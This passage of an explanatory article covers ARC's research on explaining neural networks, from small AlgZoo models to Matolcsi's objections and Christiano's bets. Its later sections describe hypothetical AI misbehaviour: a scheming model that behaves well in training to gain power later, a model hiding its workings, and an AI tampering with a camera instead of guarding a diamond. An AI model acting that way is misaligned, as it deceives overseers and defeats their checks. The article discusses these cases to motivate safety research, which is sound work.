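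new state = ReLU(A × old state + b × next number)

After the last number, a third set of weights turns the state into one logit for each position, and the model's answer is the position with the highest logit. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the quantity to explain is the model's accuracy.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | How far ARC has explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
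| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully, with an estimate that roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly, with no estimate that matches sampling |

The smallest model has two neurons. ARC's analysis led to a hand-made version that is always right and easy to follow. After the first number, x₀, its neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), which together record x₀. After the second number, x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Only the first is positive if x₀ is smaller, and only the second if x₁ is smaller.

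In the trained model, the difference between the two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive but take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the model is right. The line where x₀ equals x₁ runs through the other two, so there a₀ and a₁ would have to be equal for perfect accuracy. They differ by about 1 part in 2,048, which leaves a thin wedge of inputs that the model gets wrong. The wedge covers about 1 in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Finding this error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs, while the calculation takes only a handful of operations. The explanation's total surprise is about 40 bits, most of it from the near-equality of a₀ and a₁, and ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied.

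Checking every region this way becomes infeasible in deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and again found a better model by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

In the model with 432 parameters, ARC looked for features instead. One neuron approximately holds the largest number read before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Other neurons hold the maximum when one recent number is left out, minus the latest number. Leaving numbers out helps to find the second-largest. In the sequence 3, 7, 5, the maximum stays at 7 if 3 or 5 is left out, but falls to 5, the second-largest number, if 7 is left out. ARC used this idea to build a model with 22 neurons that is 99% accurate.

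However, the trained model has only 16 neurons, and ARC has such descriptions for five of them. Most of the other eleven have dense connections to the rest, and nobody has matched them to neurons in the hand-made model. The descriptions are also approximate, and their errors matter more as the neurons get more complex. So ARC knows a good deal about how the model works but cannot use that knowledge to estimate its accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC says that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

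By comparison, the random networks in Wu and colleagues' main experiments had over 300,000 weights. The contrast isn't entirely due to training, though. The AlgZoo model is also very narrow and applies the same weights ten times in a row, and cumulant propagation works badly on narrow networks even when their weights are random. Still, the networks people want to understand have trillions of weights, and language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo.

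ARC has posed the 432-parameter model as an open challenge. An entry must match sampling while using the same amount of compute, on average over copies of the model with noise added to their weights, so that one lucky guess doesn't count. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, one reader claims to have computed the accuracy exactly from the weights. His code is private, and in his summary he says the results take minutes to reproduce but doesn't compare the compute used with what sampling needs. He also reports that his result agrees with a sampling estimate to six decimal places. Independent sampling would need tens of billions of inputs to be that precise, so the agreement may only mean that both figures came from the same inputs. In the same discussion, Christiano says ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

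### Training only the second layer

ARC has also tried to extend its theory step by step to cover training. The simplest case is a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights stays random and only the second is trained. As before, the task is to estimate the average output for Gaussian inputs. The estimator has to match sampling for *every* choice of second-layer weights, on average over the random first layer.

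ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here. If the second-layer weights are badly chosen, the largest cumulants may be of high order, as with the ten neurons above, and the algorithm would drop them. ARC instead uses a high-degree polynomial in the inputs to approximate the sum that enters the output neuron. The polynomial's coefficients determine the cumulants of this sum, and those give the average output.

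This is the first of ARC's problems in which the estimator needs an explanation. Calculating the coefficients would take the estimator too long, so the explanation π supplies them. π has room for all the necessary coefficients as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of inputs sampling would use. ARC also believes it can learn the coefficients while gradient descent trains the second layer.

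The unsolved problem is how to compute each cumulant, which is an infinite sum of products of these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can approximate the sum by brute force. For a layer that is large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for a way to recognise and skip the negligible terms when it described this work in 2025. It reported substantial progress but no complete solution, and thought the finished algorithm might well be slower than sampling in practice. In real networks, training also changes the earlier layers.

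### Explaining a network as it trains

The matching sampling principle says only that a good explanation exists. ARC has a second version for explanations that someone could actually find, which it calls "train and explain". Let s be all the randomness used in training, meaning the starting weights and the order of the data. Then

weights = T(s), explanation = E(s), time for E ≤ constant × time for T

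where T is the training algorithm and E is an explaining algorithm made for it. E receives the same randomness as T, so it can follow every step of training and build up the explanation as structure appears in the weights. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over training runs. If explaining took exactly as long as training, developers would pay twice as much for a model. ARC considers this a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

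Watching training can reveal facts that would be hard to recover later. Suppose a training algorithm tries a million random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average may be high only because of this selection, with no internal mechanism to explain it. An explainer that has a record of the search can report that the weights are an extreme case, but it can't give a short argument that would convince someone who had not seen the search. The estimator has to use the report without checking it. ARC accepts this because the requirement already guarantees accuracy on average over training runs. If the estimator had to check explanations itself, ARC would let its running time grow by a factor equal to the number of weights, which is hardly feasible for a model with billions of weights.

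A stronger reason for watching training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This is a way to scramble programs so that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from. A program might contain an instruction to misbehave if its input solves a certain puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the program behaves like one without the instruction, and after scrambling no efficient analysis could tell the two apart. ARC's Mike Winer concludes that if a model's weights could be scrambled like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. But someone who had watched the program being written would have seen the instruction added.

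This argument concerns the worst case, and nobody has shown that gradient descent scrambles networks this way. ARC successfully analysed the 10- and 32-parameter AlgZoo models after training, so the finished weights are sometimes enough. But a method that must work even on a model with an incentive to hide its workings can't assume they will be.

Building an explanation during training also has a practical drawback, because developers often continue training a model that they or someone else trained earlier. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, says that if nobody built an explanation during the original training, ARC might have to ask the developer to start again.

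It is also unclear what form the explanation should take. ARC's current guess is some kind of compression. For example, in the circuit that always outputs TRUE, one half can be reconstructed from the other half and the instruction "negate it". ARC hopes that a method that works on random networks will also work on any network that cannot be compressed efficiently. The explanation would then be a compressed version of the trained network, and the estimator would analyse this version instead of the original. Winer admits that these ideas are half-baked, and says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be a "huge red flag".

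### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi left ARC believing that its ambitious plan had practically no chance of working. His main worry was how a search for explanations with limited resources would select what to explain. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. If the search rewards deeper explanations, it might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used. Otherwise, it might stop at "the model behaves well when people ask it to".

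That stopping point would be disastrous if the model were scheming, that is, behaving well in training only to gain power later. The explanation would need to include the model's aim and its judgement that good behaviour serves that aim. But Matolcsi points out that scheming doesn't improve the model's performance, since an honest model would score just as well. Gradient descent favours whatever improves a model's predictions, and he sees no equivalent pressure that would make an explainer reliably uncover scheming while ignoring the many other details that don't affect performance.

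He and his colleagues considered using a slow but trustworthy catastrophe detector to direct the search towards the parts of the model that affect the detector's output. They had no plan for tracing that output back through the detector.

One defence of ARC's plan is that the explainer should treat a fact as basic only if the model does. A model may simply have memorised that "Obama" follows "Barack", but a scheming model works out that it should behave well. An explanation that runs parallel to training would therefore have to include that reasoning. Matolcsi replied that this restates the hope without giving a way to achieve it. The defence does at least identify the flaw in the short explanation, which leaves out part of the computation because it stops at the model's good behaviour and omits the scheming that produces it. The remaining difficulty is designing a score that penalises this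 omission when both explanations fit the training data equally well.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs to be sparing with explanations. It now wants a single explanation, about as large as the network, that covers everything the network has learned. The estimator handles unstructured details and captures more of them the longer it runs. ARC has also dropped the idea that an explanation could simply assume the value of a queen in chess. In a fully defined environment such as a chess program, Christiano now expects ARC to explain everything, including how much losing a queen reduces a model's chance of winning. Only facts about data from the outside world may remain unexplained, and the method would favour simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack", over ones like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

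If ARC can explain all the structure a network has learned, that answers the objection about scheming, because the explanation would have to include any scheming. But this is a much larger task, and Christiano accepts that the plan now looks more ambitious and that the difficulty has moved to its earlier steps. The 432-parameter model is a test of those steps, which ARC has not yet passed.

Matolcsi's other objections concern the world outside the model. A model that uses a Python interpreter or a search engine succeeds partly because those tools work, so an explanation of its success has to account for them. People often explain such things by purpose, for example by saying that there will be food in the shop because competent employees have the job of putting it there. But the explanation that the diamond is on camera because a competent AI system has the job of keeping it there fits equally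 well whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the camera. Christiano would learn facts about the tools from data and include only those needed to predict the model's performance. He agrees that a system that builds another AI system to do its job may not know whether the new one can be trusted, and he says ARC's methods are not guaranteed to solve this.

Hilton replied that he thought the best case for the research rested on an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected the framework to be useful for something even if the full plan failed. At first he suggested that researchers could develop it without settling which facts about the world to leave unexplained. After discussing it with others, he conceded that any realistic safety application would involve models trained on real data,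 and that ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent.

### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026, Christiano says that ARC's success depends mainly on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which is a form of the no-coincidence principle. He thinks this is very likely true, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of this kind.

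Matolcsi is more doubtful, even about mathematics. His main counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which every two rows are at right angles. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple heuristic argument for it. If ARC is right, either the conjecture is false or there is a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

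Christiano's second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated ones, and he hopes it can find their explanations too, though he thinks this is less than 50% likely. The historical record is encouraging but doesn't transfer easily to networks. Mathematicians have sometimes taken centuries longer to explain a theorem than to notice it, while ARC needs the compute for explaining a network to stay in proportion to the compute for training it.

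Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. That figure depends on more than these two bets, because ARC would also have to handle real-world data and produce its estimates in time. According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually said 10–20%. These are personal judgements by people who have worked on the problem for years, and nobody has yet shown by experiment how the difficulty of explaining a network grows with its size. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
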